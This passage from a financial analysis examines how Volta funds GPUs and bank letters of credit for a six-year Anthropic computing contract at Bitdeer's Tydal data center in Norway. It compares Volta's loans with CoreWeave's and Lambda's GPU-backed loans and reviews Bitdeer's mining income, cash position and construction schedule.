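If Volta missed its rent, the bank that paid Bitdeer would take the money from the deposit. The investors who made the deposit loan would then have to recover it from Volta, so these investors, not the banks, carry most of the risk that Volta can't pay its rent.

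This protection is expensive. Interest of 11% on $1.3 billion is $143 million a year. If the deposit earns 4%, the net cost is $91 million a year, or 39% of the first year's rent. Ordinary letters of credit, at the 2% fee assumed earlier, would cost less than a third as much, but a bank would charge that little only if it trusted Volta.

Bitdeer can terminate the lease if the letters of credit are late, which may explain why the banks underwrote the $1.3 billion loan but not the chip loan. The underwriting meant that Volta could arrange the letters even if the chip loan sold badly, though it would then have four data halls and no money for the computers.

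### How a chip loan works

The borrower is usually a company set up for a single project, which owns the chips and receives the customer's payments. CoreWeave, which has used such loans more than any other neocloud, borrowed $2.6 billion in August through its subsidiary CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. DDTL stands for "delayed draw term loan", in which the borrower takes the money in stages as equipment arrives, so it doesn't pay interest on the full amount from the start. Volta's loans may not work this way.

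The owner of the chips normally pays part of their price and takes the first loss if the project goes badly. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave's August loan covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs. In a large GPU lease that SpaceX signed in December, the owner finances 85% and SpaceX pays 15% up front. The split for Tydal is not public. If the loan to Volta covers 85% of the cost of the computers, they cost about $4.4 billion and Volta needs $0.65 billion from elsewhere. If it covers 70%, they cost about $5.3 billion and Volta needs $1.6 billion.

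Once the computers are running, the customer pays into an account that the lenders control. Rent, electricity and other running costs generally come out first, because the computers would otherwise stop bringing in money. Interest and repayments come next, then any reserves the lenders require, and the owners get what is left. If the project company stops paying the lenders, they can take over the chips and usually the customer contract.

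Lenders want to be repaid while the customer is still paying and the chips still have value. In August, Lambda, another of Anthropic's suppliers, took out a $926 million chip loan with repayments matched to its contract income and the useful life of the GPUs, according to Wilson (2026), in *Lambda Closes $926MM Senior Secured Term Loan B Facility*. The loan runs until the end of 2030. CoreWeave takes about four and a half years to repay the loans that it guarantees itself, although it assumes in its accounts that its equipment lasts six years.

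Volta's loans run longer. A six-year loan from October 2026 ends in October 2032, and a six-year contract that begins when Bitdeer hands over the halls ends between December 2032 and March 2033. The lenders therefore have two to five months after the loan is due to be repaid in which Anthropic is still paying.

### An illustrative year

The calculation below assumes that the entire $10 billion pays for computing at Tydal, that both loans cost 11%, and that Volta repays the chip loan in six equal annual payments. Each payment is

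$3.712 billion × 0.11 ÷ (1 − 1.11⁻⁶) = $877 million

It is less clear how Volta would repay the deposit loan. It could use the deposit itself once Bitdeer no longer needs the letters of credit, or repay the loan from income and keep the deposit. The table includes both cases. Electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour, and the $90 million for staff, repairs and insurance is a guess.

| Millions of dollars a year | Deposit repays the $1.3 billion | Income repays the $1.3 billion |
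|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| Rent, six-year average | −250 | −250 |
| Electricity | −60 | −60 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | −90 | −90 |
| **Available for lenders** | **1,267** | **1,267** |
| Chip loan | −877 | −877 |
| Deposit loan, minus interest earned | −91 | −255 |
| **Left for the owners** | **299** | **135** |

In the cheaper case, where the deposit repays its own loan, Volta has $1.31 for every dollar it owes its lenders that year. In the other case it has $1.12, a thin margin for a company running its first large site. Lenders to projects with a single customer often want at least $1.20 or $1.30, so they would probably prefer the cheaper case.

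Tydal probably accounts for more than 80% of the $10 billion, unless the lenders let Volta leave a large part of the debt until the end. Even in the cheaper case, Volta needs around $1.37 billion a year from the site to cover its costs and debts, or 82% of what Anthropic reportedly pays in an average year. Volta could not cover them if Tydal brought in only two thirds of the contract's value, the minimum estimated earlier from the size of the loan.

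At 7% interest, Volta would pay $779 million a year on the chip loan instead of $877 million. The rate has a limited effect because most of the payment is principal, which Volta owes whatever the rate.

### What a six-month delay would do

Suppose that Bitdeer delivers the halls on time but Volta gets each half of the computers running six months late, after borrowing the full amount. Volta would owe:

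- $204 million in interest on the chip loan
- $116 million in rent
- $46 million in net interest on the deposit loan

That comes to $366 million, more than Volta has raised from its investors, with no income from Anthropic to offset it. Because projects run late, lenders often set aside part of a loan to pay interest until the customer starts paying. It is not known whether Volta has such a reserve, or how many months it would last. Volta would owe less interest if it could draw the chip loan in stages. A delay by Bitdeer would also cost Volta less, since Volta would presumably owe no rent on unfinished halls.

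If Anthropic's six years begin only when the computers work, the delay would postpone $833 million of Volta's income to the end of the contract, but Volta would still have to finish repaying the loan on the original date. Fitting the repayments into five and a half years would raise them by about 6%, or $55 million a year, which the project could afford. If the contract instead ends on a fixed date, Volta would lose the $833 million, nearly half of the $1.8 billion that the table shows left for the owners over six years.

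A longer delay could put the contract at risk. According to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the customers in CoreWeave's published contracts have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. A lender who relies on Meta's ability to pay is therefore also relying on CoreWeave's ability to build. If Volta's contract works the same way, its lenders can rely on Anthropic's commitment to pay only after the site is finished, and the company building it has no record of building such a site.

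### If the chips lose value

The resale value of the GPUs matters to the lenders mainly if Anthropic stops paying and they have to sell the chips or rent them to someone else.

The next table compares what Volta would owe on the chip loan with what the computers might be worth. It assumes the computers cost $4.4 billion and lose either 20% or 30% of their remaining value each year. The rates are illustrative, because Vera Rubin systems are too new to have a resale market.

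| End of year | Still owed | Value if it falls 20% a year | Value if it falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.24 billion | $3.49 billion | $3.06 billion |
| 2 | $2.72 billion | $2.80 billion | $2.14 billion |
| 3 | $2.14 billion | $2.24 billion | $1.50 billion |
| 4 | $1.50 billion | $1.79 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 5 | $0.79 billion | $1.43 billion | $0.73 billion |
| 6 | 0 | $1.14 billion | $0.51 billion |

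If the computers lose 20% of their value a year, they are always worth more than the debt, but at 30% the lenders are short of collateral for the first five years, by as much as $650 million after the third. Prices can fall much faster than that for a while, as they did for Genesis Cloud's graphics cards.

The lenders' two main risks are also connected. Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying when demand for AI had fallen and many other companies were selling GPUs too. Whoever took over the chips would have to keep paying for the halls or move 500 liquid-cooled racks out of Tydal.

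But computing has been scarce enough in 2026 for Anthropic to pay high prices for short-term capacity. If the shortage continued, lenders could fairly easily rent working computers with a power supply to another AI company. 李 relays a similar argument from Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, who says that demand still exceeds supply and that AI labs with large revenues can afford expensive financing. Broadcom sells AI chips, so Tan has an interest in lenders believing this.

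The value of old chips matters even more to the owners than to the lenders. If the owners put in $0.65 billion, the $299 million a year in the cheaper case returns their money in a little over two years. If they put in $1.6 billion, getting it back takes more than five years, and most of their profit depends on what six-year-old GPUs can earn after Anthropic leaves.

### Rent after Anthropic's contract ends

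Volta's customer contract lasts six years, but Volta can't leave the lease for free until ten years have passed. The Next Web calls this gap the question "any lender will ask first". Volta owes about $1.50 billion in rent for the first six years and another $1.16 billion for years seven to ten, for which it has no announced customer.

If Volta repays the chip lenders in equal installments, they will have all their money back by the time the gap begins. The rent due after that is mainly a problem for Volta's shareholders, Bitdeer and possibly the investors in the deposit loan.

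Volta could keep renting out the same computers. The $350 million or so that it would need each year for rent and electricity works out to

$350 million ÷ (36,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours) = $1.11 per GPU-hour

if customers rented every GPU around the clock. At 70% use, Volta would have to charge $1.59, plus something for staff and repairs. Anthropic pays about $5.29 if the whole contract is for Tydal. Nvidia's H100s still rented for more than that roughly three years after they came out, so these prices are plausible, though the Rubin GPUs will be twice that age.

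Volta could also remove the old computers and find a customer for the halls. Its rent in those years will be $191 to $209 per kilowatt per month. That may look cheap in 2033 if connections to the Norwegian grid are still hard to get, or expensive if too many data centers have opened. Anthropic might also renew, although by then it should have far more capacity in its own buildings.

The banks' support for the lease does less to solve the problem. It assures Bitdeer of up to $1.3 billion but doesn't reduce what Volta owes. The loan that pays for it runs only six years, so Volta would have to repay $1.3 billion in October 2032, when Bitdeer might still want the letters of credit for the remaining four years of rent. Volta could then borrow again, replace the deposit with its own savings or persuade Bitdeer to accept less protection. If Volta let the letters expire, Bitdeer might be able to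 collect on them first, since landlords often have that right when a bank does not renew.

CoreWeave's August loan has a different mismatch, because it lasts about five years while the customer contracts behind it average three, Global Data Center Hub reports. CoreWeave therefore has to find new customers for the same GPUs before it has repaid the debt. The shorter contracts let it serve companies that don't want long commitments, and they may pay more per hour. Volta's lenders avoid the risk of Volta not finding new customers in time, because its customer contract lasts as long as their loan.

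### What other borrowers paid

CoreWeave's 2026 loans are the best comparison because it borrowed against similar chips several times that year. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on CoreWeave's $8.5 billion March loan, calls it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the loan. CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points over SOFR on the floating-rate part and about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*.

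The $2.6 billion loan in August was much more expensive. The banks first marketed it at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over the benchmark but ended up at 5.5, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Bloomberg had linked that loan to capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms, so Anthropic's contracts were part of the security for two of the most expensive loans in the table.

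| Borrower, 2026 | Amount | Whose payments lenders mainly rely on | Points over SOFR | Yield or effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 | 7% |
| CoreWeave, "DDTL 5.0" | $3.1 billion | Customers and CoreWeave | 4.50 | 9% |
| Lambda, August | $0.9 billion | An investment-grade customer | 3.00 | Not public |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | Several customers and CoreWeave | 5.50 | 10.4–11% |
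| Volta, October, as marketed | $5.0 billion | Anthropic | 6.25–6.50 | 11.2–11.75% |
| CoreWeave, December | $4.3 billion | Meta | 3.25 | 7–7.5% |

The effective rates for CoreWeave come from Cape Fear Advisors' summary of its quarterly report. They include fees, so they are not exactly comparable with the yields offered to investors. The spread on the $3.1 billion loan comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, a small website, but is consistent with the 9% in CoreWeave's report. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) gives the spread for December, and the yield is what CoreWeave told investors to expect.

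CoreWeave's December loan shows that lenders had not turned against chip loans in general. Investors ordered more than $8 billion of it, nearly twice the amount on offer, and the loan was rated investment grade although CoreWeave is rated junk, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Like Volta's loans, it runs six years and pays for Nvidia equipment. The biggest differences are the operator's experience and the customer, which is Meta instead of Anthropic.

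Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's TPUs, and Broadcom promised to cover interest on most of the debt if Anthropic fell short. Investors accepted 5.75% on $24 billion of the debt Broadcom supported, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Part of the difference is explained by repayment order, since investors in the unsupported debt are repaid after the others.

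Compared with a rate of 8.5%, Volta pays about three points more for being new. But Anthropic's own borrowing rate seems to have risen by October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026), which relays a post on X, reports that Anthropic was offering Blackstone more than 10% to finance its next chip purchase. The credit-rating firm KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. If the post is right, Volta's loans yielded less than two points more than Anthropic's did at the time. Most of Volta's high rate would then reflect doubts about Anthropic and the state of the market, and only a fairly small part would reflect Volta's lack of experience.

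A guarantee from Nvidia or another large company would probably have made the loan much cheaper. If it lowered Volta's rate by 2.75 points, the gap between the two kinds of Anthropic debt, Volta would save about $100 million in interest on the chip loan in the first year, though the guarantor would want to be paid. Volta pays more interest without a guarantee, but its investors present the lack of one as an achievement.

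The yield is high even for risky corporate debt. 李 cites a forecast by Goldman Sachs analysts that about 5% of US leveraged loans (loans to companies with a lot of debt) would default in 2027, and that lenders would recover 56 cents on the dollar. That is an expected loss of 2.2% a year. At the same recovery rate, Volta's spread of at least 6.25 points would cover the losses even if 14% of such loans defaulted every year. Investors also want to be paid for uncertainty and for holding a loan that may be hard to sell, so they don't necessarily think Volta is this likely to default.

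Anthropic has had little trouble finding lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected to Anthropic's data centers and chips, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the largest AI developers. Smaller suppliers are in a weaker position. Cape Fear Advisors reports that a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore, a project in Indonesia, missed its October target for finding investors even though Nvidia had offered support.

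## Bitdeer's business and progress at Tydal by December 2026

Volta's loans are for the computers and the letters of credit. Bitdeer has to pay for the halls itself. In August it expected to spend another $500 million on them, and at the end of September it had $213.7 million in cash.

### Bitdeer's income before the lease

Bitdeer had revenue of $228.8 million in the second quarter of 2026, the last quarter before it published the terms of the lease. Most of it came from six activities:

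| Activity | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mining (its own machines at its own sites) | $168.4 million | −$2.7 million |
| Co-mining (its own machines at other companies' sites) | $25.0 million | −$3.9 million |
| Hosting other people's mining machines | $15.6 million | $1.3 million |
| AI cloud (renting out GPUs) | $14.0 million | −$2.3 million |
| Selling mining capacity by contract | $3.7 million | −$0.1 million |
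| Selling mining machines | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |

Bitdeer's hosting and machine sales made a combined profit of $1.4 million, but Sandmark was nearly right to write in its headline that the company had lost money "on every line".

A year earlier, Bitdeer's largest business had been selling mining machines, which brought in $69.5 million in the quarter. Bitdeer designs the machines itself under the name Sealminer, and it now keeps almost all of them. Michael Potter, the chief financial officer, told analysts in August that using the machines was the best way to earn cash from them in a difficult mining market.

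A miner's income depends on the price of bitcoin and on how much computing power other miners add, neither of which it controls. In the second quarter, Bitdeer produced nearly five times as many bitcoin as a year earlier, but its mining revenue only a little more than tripled, partly because the price had fallen. About every four years, the bitcoin network also halves the number of new coins it issues, and the next halving is due in 2028. Volta's rent, by contrast, is set in advance and rises by 3% a year.

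### What a megawatt earns from mining and from rent

Bitdeer does not publish its mining revenue per megawatt, but its results contain enough to calculate it. Electricity for self-mining cost $84.7 million at an average of $44 per megawatt-hour, so the machines used about 1.93 million megawatt-hours. Spread over the 2,184 hours of the quarter, that is an average load of 881 megawatts. The annual revenue per megawatt is then

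$168.4 million ÷ 881 megawatts × (8,760 ÷ 2,184) = about $0.77 million

The advertised figure for the lease, $2.4 million, is a 16-year average based only on IT megawatts. The table instead uses gross megawatts for both businesses and assumes that running the halls costs 10% of the rent every year, in line with Bitdeer's forecast of a 90% operating margin.

| Millions of dollars per gross megawatt per year | Self-mining, Q2 2026 | Volta's rent, first year | Volta's rent, 16-year average |
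|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.77 | 1.74 | 2.21 |
| Electricity | −0.39 | Volta pays | Volta pays |
| Other running costs | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| **Left before depreciation** | **0.35** | **1.57** | **1.99** |

Before depreciation, a megawatt rented to Volta should earn four and a half times as much in its first year as a megawatt used for mining. With the same machines and competition, bitcoin's price would have had to be about 2.6 times as high for mining to match the rent.

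Depreciation makes the difference larger. Mining machines become outdated within a few years, and their depreciation, together with some pay in shares, cost Bitdeer about $0.36 million per megawatt. That is slightly more than the $0.35 million left over. The halls also lose value, but more slowly. If they cost $800 million in total and last for the 16 years of the lease, depreciation would be about $0.38 million per megawatt, leaving almost $1.2 million in the first year. (The $800 million is a guess, made up of the $500 million still to spend in August and $300 million spent earlier.)

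Bitdeer still has to pay interest, head-office costs and tax out of that, but if Volta pays, the lease looks much better than mining under any reasonable estimate of these costs.

Potter argued on the August call that mining keeps a site "productive and secured" until an AI data center is ready, and that a utility is less likely to take back power that a company is using. Sandmark doubted that "productive" was the right word for a business with these results. The second-quarter figures give both some support. Self-mining brought in $77 million more than its electricity and other running costs, so it makes sense to keep running machines that Bitdeer already owns. But the $77 million did not quite cover the machines' loss of value.

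Bitdeer stopped mining at Tydal before it began collecting rent. It had completed and fully powered a 175-megawatt mining expansion there by October 2025, according to TipRanks' *Bitdeer mines 511 bitcoins in October*. The mining machines were gone by the following summer. At the second-quarter average, leaving Volta's 133 megawatts without mining for six months would cost Bitdeer about $25 million after electricity, which is small compared with the first-year rent of $232 million.

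TipRanks describes the mining expansion as "hydro-cooling", which normally means that water runs through the machines. The halls may therefore have already had some pipes and pumps that an ordinary mining hall lacks, but it is unclear whether AI racks can use them.

### The third quarter of 2026

Bitdeer reported third-quarter revenue of $320.7 million on November 10, up 89% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). Its net loss grew from $30.1 million to $125.5 million. Revenue exceeded the $256 million that analysts expected, but the loss of $0.46 per share was larger than the expected $0.34, 24/7 Wall St. reports.

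Self-mining and co-mining produced 3,855 bitcoin, which brought in $277.4 million, or 86% of Bitdeer's revenue, at an average of about $72,000 per bitcoin. If the price had been 10% lower, revenue would have fallen by roughly $28 million, more than twice the company's gross profit of $10.8 million for the quarter.

The gross margin fell from 23.4% to 3.4%. Jones (2026), in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89%*, cites the investment site OptimistFi's view that Bitdeer must turn its sites into lasting gross profit before its capital spending overwhelms shareholders. Jones concludes that Bitdeer had not yet done so. Management instead emphasizes adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items), which rose 173% to $69.6 million. This measure overstates Bitdeer's performance because it excludes depreciation, and the company's machines wear out quickly.

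Bitdeer is staying in bitcoin mining. It mined 1,355 bitcoin in September, about three times as many as a year earlier. In July it began building a factory in Nevada that should be able to make 10,000 mining machines a month, and it is spending $155 million on a site in Alberta with its own gas power plant. It sells the bitcoin it mines, and at the end of October it held none of its own, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Sells 265.5 Bitcoin as Weekly Mining Output Declines* (2026), compared with 1,502 in June 2025.

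The lease will therefore add to the mining income rather than replace it. In its first full year, it should bring in about $58 million a quarter, which would have increased third-quarter revenue by 18%. About $52 million would remain after the cost of running the halls, enough to raise adjusted EBITDA by about 75%. Volta's halls account for less than 8% of the electrical capacity Bitdeer listed as online in the summer.

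### The AI cloud and the Malaysian sites

Bitdeer's AI cloud business is similar to Volta's but smaller. Its revenue rose from $1.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $20.4 million a year later, but that was still only 6% of Bitdeer's total revenue.

Most of the planned growth is in Malaysia, where Bitdeer is a tenant. It had 2 megawatts running at Cyberjaya in July and was adding another 9.5. It also signed a ten-year lease for 21.7 IT megawatts at Johor Bahru, due in the first quarter of 2027. In September it added a 65.1-megawatt data center on its existing campus there, which brought its secured AI cloud capacity to 206.5 megawatts, according to The Datatech Times' *Bitdeer AI adds 65MW Johor facility as AI cloud pipeline tops $7bn* (2026). By the November results, that capacity had reached about 332 IT megawatts, or 2.7 times what Volta rents at Tydal.

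Bitdeer's backlog of signed AI cloud commitments was worth about $2.9 billion at the end of September. Orders for the GPUs it already had would bring in about $86 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026). At that rate, earning the full backlog would take about 34 years, so nearly all of it depends on GPUs that Bitdeer has yet to install. Bitdeer warned that the backlog may not indicate future revenue, which depends on the data centers having power, the GPUs being installed and customers keeping their commitments.

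If the backlog consists mostly of five-year contracts, which chief executive Jihan Wu said were Bitdeer's focus, it would bring in around $580 million a year, twice Volta's average rent. But Volta buys its own computers, while Bitdeer has to finance those in its cloud. The lower estimate for Volta's computers is $4.4 billion for 121 IT megawatts. At that rate, filling 332 megawatts would cost about $12 billion. Older chips would be cheaper, but Bitdeer would still need to borrow several times what it owes now.

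The existing cloud is also weak evidence of what the larger one will earn. It had 4,328 GPUs in September, so $86 million a year works out to about $2.27 per GPU-hour. The business cost more to run than it brought in during the second quarter, even though 95% of its GPUs were in use at the end of June.

### Share sales, debt and the loan for Tydal

Bitdeer's shares rose and then fell back when it published the terms of the lease on August 4. They fell 15% on August 10, the day of the second-quarter results, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miner Bitdeer's shares sink 15% despite revenue growth* (2026). That drop was probably due partly to the $92.3 million loss and partly to a filing the same day that allowed Bitdeer to sell up to $1 billion of new shares.

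These are "at-the-market" sales, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the current price. Bitdeer had raised $457 million this way in the second quarter. Potter called that prudent and said it was partly meant to keep Tydal on schedule. The number of Class A shares grew from 191.2 million to 227.4 million in six months, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Revenue Jumps 47% as Bitcoin Production Surges Nearly Fivefold* (2026). With Class V shares included, the stake of an investor who bought none of the new shares shrank by 13%.

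Bitdeer seems to have sold few shares in the third quarter. Dividing the quarter's loss by the loss per share gives an average of about 273 million shares outstanding, compared with 272 million at the end of June. Over the same three months, its cash fell from $496.3 million to $213.7 million.

Bitdeer also owed about $1.8 billion at the end of June. Of that, $517 million was due within a year, almost all of it to a related party (a lender connected to Bitdeer). Such a lender may be more willing than a bank to extend the loan, but Bitdeer could not have repaid it from its September cash. Interest cost $32 million in the second quarter, or about $130 million a year at that rate. Tydal should bring in about $209 million after running costs in its first full year. That would cover the existing interest and leave about $79 million towards the interest on a new loan for the site.

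Bitdeer planned to pay for the remaining work at Tydal with a loan secured on the project. It told analysts that the loan would cover the whole $500 million and provide "significant additional capital" for other projects. Potter expected project loans to meet much of the company's remaining funding needs in 2026. No such loan for Tydal is known to have closed by early December.

The delay may be connected to Volta's financing. Haris Basit, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, said the banks' letters of credit backing Volta's rent would help Bitdeer borrow on good terms. Those letters depend on Volta's $1.3 billion deposit loan, which is also not known to have closed. Bitdeer's lenders have good reason to wait until the letters are issued.

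Meanwhile, Bitdeer has to keep paying for construction. If it spent the $500 million evenly between the August call and the handover of Volta's last halls, it would need about $65 million a month. In the second quarter, it spent $116 million, or about $39 million a month, on data centers, GPUs and freight at all its sites. Suppliers may accept later payment, and Bitdeer can sell more shares if the loan is late. Still, an investment analysis published by Webull lists funding and execution at Tydal as the main risks for shareholders and cites Bitdeer's "thin cash runway".

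Basit described the project as much cheaper than a new data center. The remaining $500 million is about $4.1 million per IT megawatt for Volta's halls, while new AI data centers commonly cost $10 million or more per IT megawatt, excluding computers. But Basit's figure excludes the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that Potter said Bitdeer had already invested, partly in the former mine. If that was $300 million, the total would still be low, at $6.6 million per IT megawatt. It is unclear whether the $500 million also covers the two halls that Volta is not renting. If it does, the cost per megawatt would be lower.

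### Whether the halls will be ready on time

By December 2025, Bitdeer had ordered substations and other equipment with long delivery times for Tydal, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Lifts November Bitcoin Output* (2025). In August 2026, Basit said that effectively all such equipment was on order and should arrive before the handover dates. Hundreds of people were working at the site, but they still had to install the equipment and then test it as a complete system, a stage he called critical. He said an engineering analysis indicated that Bitdeer would meet both dates, and that no single item stood out as a likely cause of delay.

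This is the most detailed public account of the work, but it is four months old and comes from a company with every reason to reassure investors. It also predates Statnett's freeze on new grid reservations. Bitdeer's record with its other dates is poor:

| Project | Earlier date | Latest known date |
|---|---|---|
| Tydal, first half of Volta's halls | December 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
| Tydal, second half of Volta's halls | December 2026 | March 31, 2027 |
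| Tydal, the other two halls | December 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| AI data center at Knoxville, Tennessee | Fourth quarter of 2026, for 35 MW | Third quarter of 2027, for 86 MW |
| AI data center at Wenatchee, Washington, 13 MW | Fourth quarter of 2026 | None given |
| Mining expansion at Massillon, Ohio, 21 MW | November 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |

The earlier dates for Tydal come from the March 2026 announcement, when the whole campus was due by December. The two American AI projects are late mainly because Bitdeer changed the designs. At Knoxville, it combined two smaller projects into one because customers wanted more capacity in one place. Wenatchee needs a new design for Nvidia's latest GPUs. A redesign is less likely at Tydal, which has a customer and a chosen type of computer.

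Massillon is a more worrying precedent. Bitdeer blamed the delay there on late deliveries of important electrical components, and Tydal's schedule also depends on electrical equipment arriving on time.

By early December, there was no public sign that Bitdeer had abandoned the December 31 target or finished a hall. EconoTimes and 24/7 Wall St. mention no new date in their accounts of the November results. Evertiq's Swedish site described the expansion as still in progress on October 20, and a Norwegian interview in mid-November with Haakon Bryhni, the chairman of Tydal Data Center, did not mention a delay. The target therefore probably still stood in November, but it is uncertain whether Bitdeer will meet it.

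Volta still has to install the computers after the handover. The first half of the capacity would hold around 250 of the 500 racks implied by Volta's loan. As far as is known, neither Volta nor Dell has announced that any racks have arrived.

In August, Digi.no quoted a forecast that Tydal would be Norway's largest operating AI data center once finished. But Epoch AI projects that the site near Narvik will have 92 IT megawatts at the end of 2026, more than the 60.5 that Bitdeer is due to hand over at Tydal by then. Tydal's second half would bring it to 121 megawatts, making it the larger site unless Narvik had grown past that by then.

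Wu told analysts that finishing Tydal would bring in money and give Bitdeer credibility as a data center builder. He said it was the company's main focus in Europe, ahead of looking for more sites there.

### Plans for the other 47 megawatts

In August, Bitdeer had not yet decided whether to use its two remaining halls for its own cloud or rent them out, perhaps to Volta. Wu sounded more certain about the cloud than Basit did. He said that interested customers were already talking to Bitdeer about the capacity, but that Malaysia came first.

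Renting out the halls would be easier for Bitdeer because the tenant would buy the computers. At Volta's starting rate, the halls would earn about $82 million a year. If Bitdeer ran its own cloud there, it could bring in close to $590 million a year at the price Anthropic pays Volta, if the whole $10 billion is for Tydal. But Bitdeer would first have to find $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion to fill the halls with computers, based on the estimated cost of Volta's, on top of what it needs for Malaysia.
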